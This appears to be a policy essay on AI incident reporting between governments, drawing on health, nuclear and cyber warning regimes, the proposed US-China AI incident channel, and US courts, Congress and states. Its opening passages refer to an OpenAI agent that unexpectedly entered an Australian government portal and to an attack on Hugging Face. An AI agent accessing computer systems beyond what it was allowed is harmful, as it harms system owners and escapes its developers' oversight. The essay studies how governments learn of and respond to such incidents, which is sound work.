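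ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its explanation shows why a law has to define carefully when the reporting period starts. New York's 72 hours run from when a company determines that an incident occurred, so a company that took four weeks to determine this could report the same day and still meet the deadline.

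None of the three reporting rules clearly applied to the incident, and complying with all of them would not have guaranteed Australia a warning. New York's law was not yet in force. The incident probably fell outside California's definition because nobody died or was hurt. A breach of a statistics portal might not count as serious under the EU's rules, and a report under them would have gone to Brussels. If the deadlines had applied and run from 12 August, New York's would have fallen on 15 August, the Code of Practice's five days for a cybersecurity breach would have ended on 17 August, and California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August. OpenAI's email came two weeks after the last of these dates.

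OpenAI first told Services Australia, in a five-paragraph email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. Albanese objected to the method as well as the delay. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was away, told reporters that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the incident when they met earlier in September. OpenAI evidently had access to senior members of the Australian government. It could also have called the Signals Directorate, which takes reports of cyber incidents at any hour.

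The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia took four days, including a weekend, to pass the email to the cyber agency, and eleven days to ask OpenAI a question. These delays matter less than the earlier ones only because the agent had stopped long before. If it had still been running, Australia would have lost most of a week.

No government appears to have warned another. In the published accounts, OpenAI wrote to an Australian agency, and Australian agencies then told each other. US officials may have spoken privately to their Australian counterparts, since the two countries' intelligence services work closely together, but neither government has said so. It isn't clear that the US government knew about the incident, and OpenAI had no general federal duty to report it.

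Australia then set up a taskforce to review how it handles cyber incidents involving AI. The prime minister's department leads it, with help from the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI safety institute and Services Australia. Its findings will inform a planned law on AI standards. With so many bodies involved, the taskforce could usefully create a single address for companies and foreign governments to write to about future incidents.

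### Health, nuclear and cyber warnings

Governments have had to warn each other about disease and radiation for decades. The most developed of these warning systems is the International Health Regulations, which almost every country has joined. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and, if the event qualifies, another 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) through the country's national focal point, which must be reachable at all times.

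Governments must always notify the WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox. For most other events, officials answer four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO, even if it isn't yet certain that the event is an international emergency. If it can't answer the questions yet, it can consult the WHO in confidence.

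An AI version could use four criteria: whether the harm is serious, whether the system did something its developer didn't expect, whether it has reached or could reach computers abroad, and whether other governments are likely to block the model. The Medicare incident would have met at least two, because the agent's behaviour was unexpected and crossed a border. This design seems right to me only if warnings are easy to send and nobody treats them as admissions of fault.

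A country can suffer for warning others promptly, as South Africa did in 2021. It reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, to the WHO on 24 November, and within about two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. A government might similarly fear that reporting an accident with its leading AI company's model would lead other countries to ban the model. Governments that want early warnings should therefore agree beforehand not to punish a country merely for sending one.

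The 72-hour limit is hard to meet even for a well-run state. If Australia had faced the same limit from 11 September, when its staff read OpenAI's email, it would have had until 14 September to warn other countries that the same agent might have visited them. Its own cyber agency did not hear about the incident until 15 September.

Focal points also have trouble inside their own governments. In late 2019, Corinne Packer and colleagues surveyed all 196 countries in the system, and 121 answered. Most focal points knew how to notify the WHO and believed they had the expertise. But many reported that other ministries didn't cooperate or share information, that their computer systems were too poor for fast work, or that they lacked the authority to report a possible emergency. The survey relied on officials' own accounts, and the countries that didn't answer may have had worse problems. Amendments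 that took effect for most countries in September 2025 require each government to name a national authority to coordinate the work. An AI contact point will need the same backing and the authority to send a warning without asking permission.

Governments created the nuclear notification system after the Soviet Union failed to warn other countries about the Chernobyl accident. Reactor 4 exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactive material on their shoes. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later.

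The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It covers accidents at facilities belonging to the state or to private companies under its jurisdiction. The state must report details such as the time, place, likely cause and expected course of the accident, then provide updates and answer questions promptly. The convention sets no numerical threshold for radiation and instead applies when a release "could be of radiological safety significance" to another state.

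An AI agreement could copy nearly all of this. The main difference is that other countries can detect radiation themselves. Sweden could measure the fallout and ask Moscow about it, but an AI agent may leave only a few odd entries in a server's records, and only the company that ran it may be able to explain them. This makes it harder for governments to check whether others are keeping a promise to report AI accidents.

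Governments have a more modest arrangement for serious cyber incidents, a UN directory opened in 2024 in which each country can list a diplomatic contact and a technical one. More than a hundred countries have joined. UN staff test the contacts every six months by sending a message and checking who replies. Joining is voluntary, and members don't promise to warn anybody. But the directory gives governments a simple way to find whom to contact, and they could use it for AI incidents now, since most of those so far have been intrusions into computers. It would not have helped OpenAI, because it is for governments.

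A working line doesn't help if the other government won't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese government declined the call.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The newest system began as an American proposal. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's offices in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty, and that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the talks. The Chinese readout listed AI among the subjects but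 didn't mention the proposal. Within a week, both governments had announced the notification channel.

The two announcements settle little beyond the channel's existence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments as agreeing "to establish" a channel, but neither committed to sending a warning through it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the channel is best understood as a political commitment.

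The largest gap is the lack of a clear threshold for warning the other government. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't say what counts as an incident. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

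The Medicare incident shows how much these triggers differ. If it had happened to a Chinese ministry's website, Triolo's trigger would have required a call and Chan's would not. Under the original American test of a national security event, the answer might have depended on which official applied it. A low threshold would produce many calls about minor intrusions, but they would give the staff practice and make a serious call less alarming. With a high threshold, the first call would probably come during a crisis, between people who had never spoken.

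Neither government has said who will answer a warning. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry places the talks under the two countries' regular trade consultations. Bessent and He meet often and can both reach their leaders, which is an advantage. But trade negotiators don't normally work overnight, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the consultations when one government needs to warn the other. Triolo told VOA that the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutions. In the United States, they could come from CAISI.

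It is also unclear which warnings the armed forces would handle. At the September summit the two governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). If an American company's agent strayed into a Chinese naval network, both sides would need to know which line to use, and preferably they would use the same one. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argued that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

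Both governments also need to hear about incidents from their own companies before they can warn anyone, a step Triolo put first. China is ahead on cyber incidents, because rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators only hours to report serious ones to the authorities, but those rules don't cover every kind of AI failure. In the United States, the main legal duties to report AI incidents come from states, and the federal review of how agencies learn of them isn't due until about February 2027. American officials could therefore have no information to send, however capable they are.

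If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would want to know how to stop it, what it had copied, and whether the American account was true. American officials might be reluctant to answer, because the details could reveal how the model works or which flaw it found. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. A duty to acknowledge each message and answer a short list of questions, as in the nuclear convention, would reduce that risk without exposing much.

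Politics may limit how detailed the rules can become. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two countries agreeing on a form and a deadline would hardly amount to global governance, but an American negotiator who proposed binding thresholds could expect objections from her own side.

The November meetings added less than the announcements suggested. On 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify a threshold for alerts, staffing or duties after an alert. Bessent had narrowed the subject slightly by describing warnings from a government about *its* models. Read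 literally, that wording leaves out an incident in which a criminal in China misuses an American model, or the reverse, because it isn't obvious whose model that is for this purpose.

In its readout of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published a readout when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

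Bessent was more specific on television the same day, but about weapons. He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in any military decision made by AI, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. No written statement from the talks contains either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so a Chinese official could not use one to confirm what Xi had agreed to.

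None of this specified when the people who will run the incident channel should use it. They could start without waiting for the leaders. The two governments could exchange telephone numbers for offices open all night, agree on the language of the first message, and test the line twice a year, as the UN does with its cyber directory. By late November, neither had announced doing so.

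## When legislatures, courts or states within a federation take a different line

Even if the United States and China agree on telephone numbers and a threshold, Bessent can't promise that Congress, a federal judge or California will follow the agreement. None of them reports to him or the president, but their actions could still put the United States in breach of a binding agreement.

An executive can influence legislatures, courts and states. It can brief legislators before it makes a promise to another government and ask them to pass any law the promise needs. It can argue its case in court, and it can sue a state or offer it money. But it can't order a senator to withdraw a letter, a judge to change a ruling or a governor to veto a bill. It can at least tell the other government beforehand which parts of the promise depend on decisions it doesn't control.

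Most foreign governments only observe these disagreements, but some lose something that a minister promised them, and a few believe a promise that the minister had no power to keep.

### Letters, visits and money

In early 2015 the United States and five other powers were negotiating with Iran over limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. On 9 March, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton organised it two months after becoming a senator, and all but seven of his Republican colleagues signed, according to The Iran Primer's *GOP Letter and Responses*. The senators suggested that the Iranians might not fully understand the American constitution. They wrote that if Congress did not approve a deal, the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen", as The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP senators warn Iran on potential nuclear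 deal* reported. They also pointed out that President Barack Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain for years.

Obama replied that the senators seemed to want "common cause with the hard-liners in Iran", according to WNYC's *47 GOP Senators Tell Iran They May Not Honor A Nuclear Deal*. A commentator on the international law blog Opinio Juris thought the letter described American law accurately but might intrude on the president's role (*47 US Senators Send Iran's Leader an Unnecessary(?) Primer*, 2015). The letter did contain a small mistake, since the Senate consents to treaties and the president ratifies them. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, answered that a new American president would inherit the country's obligations under international law. Some Americans wanted to prosecute the senators under the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids private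 diplomacy in disputes with the United States. No court has ever convicted anyone under the act, and prosecutors did not charge the senators.

Negotiators finished the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015. Opponents in the Senate fell short of the 60 votes needed to force a vote on rejecting it. The State Department later told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. On 8 May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the deal and began restoring sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits.

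The senators had described the risk correctly, but the sequence doesn't prove that their letter caused the withdrawal. Trump had campaigned against the deal and already had the power to leave it. In October 2017 he refused to certify it under a 2015 law, giving Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a fast procedure. The Republican majority let the 60 days pass without doing so. If Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, people would probably remember the letter as a failed stunt.

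The Senate's approval might not have saved the deal. The Senate approved a treaty with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and Trump still withdrew from it in 2019. Approval probably makes it harder for a president to leave an agreement, but doesn't prevent it.

The letter did not mislead Iran. Three years later, Iran lost sanctions relief that the American executive had promised, because a new president changed the policy.

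A legislator's trip abroad can also disrupt talks between governments. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, after President Biden had said that the military thought the trip was a bad idea. His secretary of state said the decision was Pelosi's alone. China still cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended others on climate change and crime. The US government had not promised to keep legislators away from Taiwan, and China could see that the president and the speaker disagreed, but it held the executive responsible. China could likewise suspend a channel for AI incidents over something a legislator did.

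A legislature has more control when the executive needs money. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending its budget on bilateral dealings with China. The office still spent about $3,500 on innovation talks with Chinese officials that May. Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress couldn't use its control of spending to choose whom the president's staff talked to, but Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law. No court settled the question. Officials who plan a dialogue on testing methods therefore need to check their budget for similar restrictions.

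Finally, a legislature can refuse to approve a treaty. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it 51 to 48 in 1999. The vote disappointed the other signatories but didn't break a promise to them, because the treaty required ratification as well as a signature.

In late 2026 the main dispute between Congress and the president over AI and China concerned chips. The administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to put tighter controls into the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If it passed, no president could offer those chips in a negotiation without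 going back to Congress. By the end of November Congress had only debated the controls. If enacted, they could block sales that the administration had allowed, although permission for an American company to sell is weaker than a promise to Beijing.

The Democrats won both houses in November's elections, so the executive will face less friendly committees from January. Lau and colleagues also report that a new bipartisan House caucus plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in companies and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. This could help Congress respond sensibly, but a foreign embassy might then hear two American accounts of the same incident within hours of each other.

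### A promise the president could not enforce

The United States left the Iran deal because a president no longer wanted it. In *Medellín v. Texas*, by contrast, a president tried to uphold an international obligation, but the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so by order.

José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the authorities to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they never did. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) over his case and others. In *Avena*, decided on 31 March 2004, the court held that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 named Mexicans. The United States had to review and reconsider their convictions and sentences,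 even if state rules said that a prisoner had raised the violation too late.

President George W. Bush accepted the ICJ's judgment in *Avena*. On 28 February 2005 he signed a memorandum stating that the United States would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later his government withdrew from the protocol that had let Mexico sue, which prevented new cases of this kind but did not cancel the existing judgment. Medellín asked the Texas courts for a review. They refused because he had missed the state's deadline for raising the issue. They held that neither the ICJ nor the president could change that.

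In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Bush administration supported Medellín before the U.S. Supreme Court. Ted Cruz, who later signed the letter to Iran, argued for Texas. Six of the nine justices sided with the state.

Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between an obligation of the United States and a rule that American judges must apply. *Avena* created an obligation, which the American Society of International Law describes as undisputed. But under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions, and Roberts read this as a promise that its political branches would act later. Under the Charter, a country takes a complaint of non-compliance to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Congress could have passed a law making *Avena* enforceable in American courts, but it hadn't.

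The court then asked whether Bush could do this without Congress. It used Justice Robert Jackson's test from a 1952 case about the government's seizure of steel mills. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised him to act, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when he acts against its will. The court put Bush in the weakest position because the Senate had approved these treaties on the understanding that they would not change domestic law by themselves. It agreed that he had compelling reasons. Earlier presidents had settled private financial claims by agreement with foreign governments, and Congress had long accepted this, but no president had ordered state courts to reopen final criminal judgments.

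Justice Stephen Breyer and two others dissented, arguing that judges could apply the treaty obligation directly because the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority but urged Texas to give Medellín the review voluntarily, because it would place very little burden on the state.

In July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while the court considered a new request from Mexico. A bill in Congress to put *Avena* into effect made no progress, and Texas executed him on 5 August. The ICJ ruled the following January that the United States had breached its order, as the country had breached a similar order in the LaGrand case. By contrast, Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51 Mexican nationals covered by *Avena*, six weeks after that judgment.

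Mexico therefore did not get the review that the United States owed it. Bush's memorandum may also have misled Mexico for three years about whether he could deliver it, although his lawyers seem to have believed he could.

An AI agreement could fail for the same reason. Suppose a president promises to warn Ruritania about every serious AI incident. He can order federal agencies to send the warnings, but he would probably need Congress to pass a law requiring companies to report incidents to those agencies. If he promises to keep Ruritania's test results secret, a state judge may still order a company to produce them in a lawsuit. Ruritania's negotiators should ask which law supports each part of the promise and, where a new law is needed, what happens if Congress never passes it.

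The United States has had the same trouble with European courts. The European Commission approved two schemes it had negotiated with Washington for moving Europeans' personal data to American companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged both, and the EU's Court of Justice struck them down in 2015 and 2020. The court found that they did not protect Europeans adequately, particularly from American surveillance. More than 5,000 companies had signed up to the second scheme. The Americans lost both schemes even though the Commission had not changed its position. After 2015, they knew that another judgment could end the replacement.

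### The one-voice doctrine

American judges often say that the country must speak with one voice abroad. The federal government uses this argument against states, and presidents use it against Congress. The argument usually starts with *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936). Congress had let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright company with selling machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given him too much of its power. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Supreme Court, upheld the ban and called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.

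Sutherland took this phrase from a speech John Marshall, later chief justice, made in Congress in 1800. Marshall was defending President John Adams for handing a fugitive to Britain under a treaty, so he was describing a president carrying out an agreement the Senate had already approved. Sutherland also didn't need such a broad claim to decide the case, because Roosevelt had Congress's permission.

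In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law on trade with Burma, whose military rulers were abusing human rights. The 1996 law restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business there. Three months after it passed, Congress imposed milder sanctions and told the president to develop a joint strategy with other countries. Japan and the EU objected to the Massachusetts law and filed complaints against the United States at the World Trade Organization. The Court reasoned that a president can't bargain effectively over sanctions if he can't offer to lift all of them. The judgment referred to the country speaking with one voice, but its legal basis was the state law's conflict with an act of Congress.

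In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the president had no such act to rely on. California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. Clinton had agreed with Germany in 2000 that a German foundation would handle these claims, and promised that his government would use its best efforts to persuade states to leave the claims to the foundation. The agreement had no clause overriding state law, but the court held by five votes to four that California's law interfered with the president's policy and couldn't be enforced. *Medellín* later confined this line of cases to a narrow practice of settling claims.

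*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) concerned a conflict between the president and Congress over a 2002 law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace in their passports. The United States then recognised no country's sovereignty over the city. Some Palestinians took the law as a change in American policy, and the State Department had to tell its diplomats to explain that it wasn't one. Neither Bush nor Obama applied the law. The Supreme Court sided with them because only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory, and the country needs a single answer on that question. But it refused to endorse Sutherland's wider claim that the president is the country's "sole organ" in foreign relations. Roberts wrote in dissent that the court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of Congress in foreign affairs.

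Scholars have criticised the doctrine as a poor description of the constitution. Sarah Cleveland argued in *Crosby and the "One-Voice" Myth in U.S. Foreign Relations* (2001) that the constitution's text and history divide power over foreign relations, and that states have often acted on matters that concern other countries. Congress regulates foreign trade and declares war, the Senate must consent to treaties, and the president receives ambassadors and commands the armed forces. In *Beyond One Voice* (2014), David Moore recommended dropping the doctrine. He found that courts had used it to favour different branches in different cases, even though it is supposed to identify who speaks for the country.

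The best argument for the doctrine is practical. If Massachusetts angers Japan, Japan can retaliate against the whole country, and Massachusetts bears only a small part of the harm. But Congress can solve that problem by passing a law, as it did over Burma. The critics seem right that a general wish for unity shouldn't decide cases where the constitution gives several bodies a say.

Any of the four cases would have been hard to use to strike down a state's AI safety law in 2026, because Congress had passed no act that clearly conflicted with such laws, there was no settlement with another country like the one with Germany, and testing AI models does not involve recognising governments.

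### State laws on AI

California and New York have written most of the American rules that bind developers of the most powerful models, including the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025 to try to stop states from regulating AI. He objected to having 50 different sets of rules and called for one "minimally burdensome" national standard. Two attempts to block state rules had already failed in Congress, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and Congress then declined to put a similar ban in a defence bill.

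The order doesn't cancel any state law, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) points out. It tells federal agencies to find ways to do so:

| Instruction | Deadline in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Form a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January | The attorney general formed it on 9 January |
| List "onerous" state laws | 11 March | The Commerce Department had published no list by late April |
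| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement on 1 July |
| Recommend a law to Congress | None | The White House published a four-page framework on 20 March |

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted on 29 April that the list had still not been published. This delayed other parts of the plan. States on the list were to lose access to some federal broadband money, and the timetable for a proceeding on a national reporting standard was to run from the list's publication.

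On 24 April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against a state AI law for the first time (Justice Department, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado over a law that required companies to prevent their AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Its press release mentioned national security but no foreign government or international commitment. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado politicians had been trying to amend the law before the department got involved, so its involvement was not the only reason for the change. In July, the FTC was still targeting the repealed version, according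 to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

A short letter from the White House may have had more effect than the litigation. In February, one of its offices wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents. The letter included no legal reasons, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

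Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described such interventions as an improvised substitute for a federal policy. They work best on politicians from the president's own party. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack predictable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A foreign government may learn more from the evidence in the case than from a federal readout, but it shouldn't treat Bonta's complaint as the American position on the incident.

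Nobody in Washington had promised foreign governments that states would stop regulating AI, so those governments have heard a debate rather than a broken promise. A government whose embassy reported only Trump's statements might still wrongly conclude that American developers face no binding safety rules, even though OpenAI has to report some incidents to California.

The dispute with the states could also weaken a federal promise to tell Beijing about AI incidents. If the administration persuaded courts to strike down the states' reporting requirements before Congress created a federal one, it would learn of fewer incidents and have less to share.

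Congress may settle the matter through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July that covers developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. The original version would bar states from imposing new duties on these developers in three areas, including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

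At a debate in Washington in December, Fiefia suggested a different division, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states would keep subjects such as fraud and children's safety online. This would suit foreign governments well, since AI diplomacy is mostly about catastrophic risks. The technology industry's representative wanted consistent national rules for both kinds of issue.

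States can also deal with foreign governments themselves. The US Constitution requires them to get Congress's consent for an agreement with a foreign power, but courts have long applied this only to agreements that threaten federal authority. In 2019 the Justice Department sued California for linking its carbon permit market with Quebec's, arguing partly that the state was interfering with the president's foreign policy. A federal judge rejected that argument in 2020, and the markets remained linked.

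No US state appears to have made an agreement with a foreign government to test AI models or exchange incident warnings. States' memoranda with other countries are mostly about trade, investment and research. California could probably arrange to send Australia copies of reports about Australian websites, if its confidentiality rules allowed it. It would have more difficulty promising to keep an American model off the market at Australia's request, because that would look much more like running its own foreign policy.

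### Dissent in a parliamentary system

A British government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, so it is less likely than an American president to promise something the legislature then rejects. But in August 2013, when David Cameron, the prime minister, wanted to join American air strikes on Syria after a chemical attack, the Commons voted against him by 285 to 272. He gave way at once, and the United States lost an ally it had expected to join the strikes, though Cameron had said publicly that Parliament would vote first.

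Disagreement over AI has been milder. On 7 September 2026 the British government published an update on its AI policy that listed no bill on the most powerful models. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee includes MPs and members of the House of Lords from several parties. It can question ministers and publish its conclusions, and the government normally replies, but the committee can't make ministers introduce a bill. Other governments could find the British position in September in the update. The committee's report showed what some legislators wanted, and perhaps what a future government might do.

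The committee's dissent harmed nobody abroad, and foreign officials had more reason to be confused by the government itself. In July 2024, ministers announced in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, that they would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the committee's demand was closer to that announcement than the government's update was.

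## What research shows about mixed signals and the credibility of commitments

When a parliamentary committee or a group of senators contradicts a minister, foreign officials must decide how much to trust the minister's promises. Political scientists have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly by looking at threats of war. They disagree about whether division makes a government less believable, and some argue that it can make the government more believable.

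### Four theories of divided government

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with ministries, legislators and interest groups at home. Putnam called the range of deals that people at home would accept a "win-set".

Suppose Ruritania and its neighbour are negotiating a deadline for incident warnings. The neighbour wants 24 hours but would accept up to 72. Ruritania's government wants 72 and would accept 24, but its parliament will reject anything under 48. This rules out the deadlines the neighbour likes best, so the two governments will probably settle between 48 and 72 hours. If the parliament insisted on at least 96, there would be no deal. A constraint at home can therefore strengthen a negotiator, but only if it leaves room for a deal and the other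 government believes it is real.

Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national income, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States promised to remove its controls on oil prices by the end of 1980. The German and Japanese finance ministries opposed the stimulus, and President Jimmy Carter's closest political aides opposed the oil decision. But a faction in each government already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to get it. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder.

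The governments kept almost all of their Bonn promises. A foreign official who dismissed the chancellor's promise because the German finance ministry had objected would have been wrong. However, Bonn was an unusually successful summit, so it can't show how often divided governments keep their promises. In *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, Milne (2011) used archives from the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's theory.

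Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) explains why a leader's threats can be believed in terms of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down in public. In Fearon's model, two leaders in a crisis choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does more damage as the crisis goes on. A leader who is bluffing therefore has good reason to back down early, so the longer a leader holds out, the more the opponent should believe that he would fight. On this theory, dissent at home weakens a threat if it means that fewer voters would punish the leader for dropping it.

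In *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, Schultz (1998) added to a model of crisis bargaining an opposition party that also says publicly whether it supports using force. The opposition wants to win the next election, so it has no reason to help the government bluff. It would rather support a threat that is likely to succeed and oppose one that is likely to end badly. A foreign government can therefore learn more from the opposition's support than from the government's own words. In a later book, Schultz used the example of the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when leading members of Britain's Liberal opposition backed the Conservative government's demand that French troops leave a fort on the upper Nile, and France withdrew them.

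The same openness can hurt a government when the opposition disagrees. Ramsay, in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, quotes a complaint about the effect of the Labour Party's speeches during the 1956 Suez crisis. His model suggests that such speeches can reveal to a rival state what the government privately knows. The rival can believe them because the opposition is publicly competing for votes, not speaking for the government.

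In Graham Allison's explanation, mixed signals need not be deliberate. His 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis described policy as the result of bargaining among officials who see the problem from different departments. The result may be something that none of them planned. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the crisis, an American spy plane on a routine mission strayed over Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev asked President John F. Kennedy whether it was a provocation. Kennedy had not ordered the incursion, but from Moscow it could have looked like preparation for an attack. Foreign officials who assume that contradictory signals are deliberate will sometimes infer a plan that doesn't exist.

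### How much should a listener update?

These theories lead to different advice partly because dissent means different things in different countries. This example uses invented numbers to show how a listener can account for those differences.

Ruritania's neighbour thinks there is a 60% chance that Ruritania will keep its promise to send incident warnings. Then a Ruritanian official says in an interview that the promise was foolish. The neighbour's diplomats estimate from experience that officials publicly object to 30% of the promises Ruritania keeps and 60% of those it breaks.

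Out of 100 such promises, Ruritania would keep 60, and officials would object to 18 of them. It would break 40, and officials would object to 24. The neighbour now knows that it is dealing with one of the 42 promises that drew an objection. Ruritania keeps 18 of those, or 43%. Bayes's theorem gives the same result in one line:

P(kept | dissent) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.43

Now suppose Ruritanian officials complain often, objecting to 60% of the promises Ruritania keeps and 65% of those it breaks. The same interview then lowers the neighbour's belief only to 58%, because officials would probably have complained either way.

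The neighbour can also learn from silence, as the table shows.

| How officials behave | Object when the promise will be kept | Object when it will be broken | Belief after an objection | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
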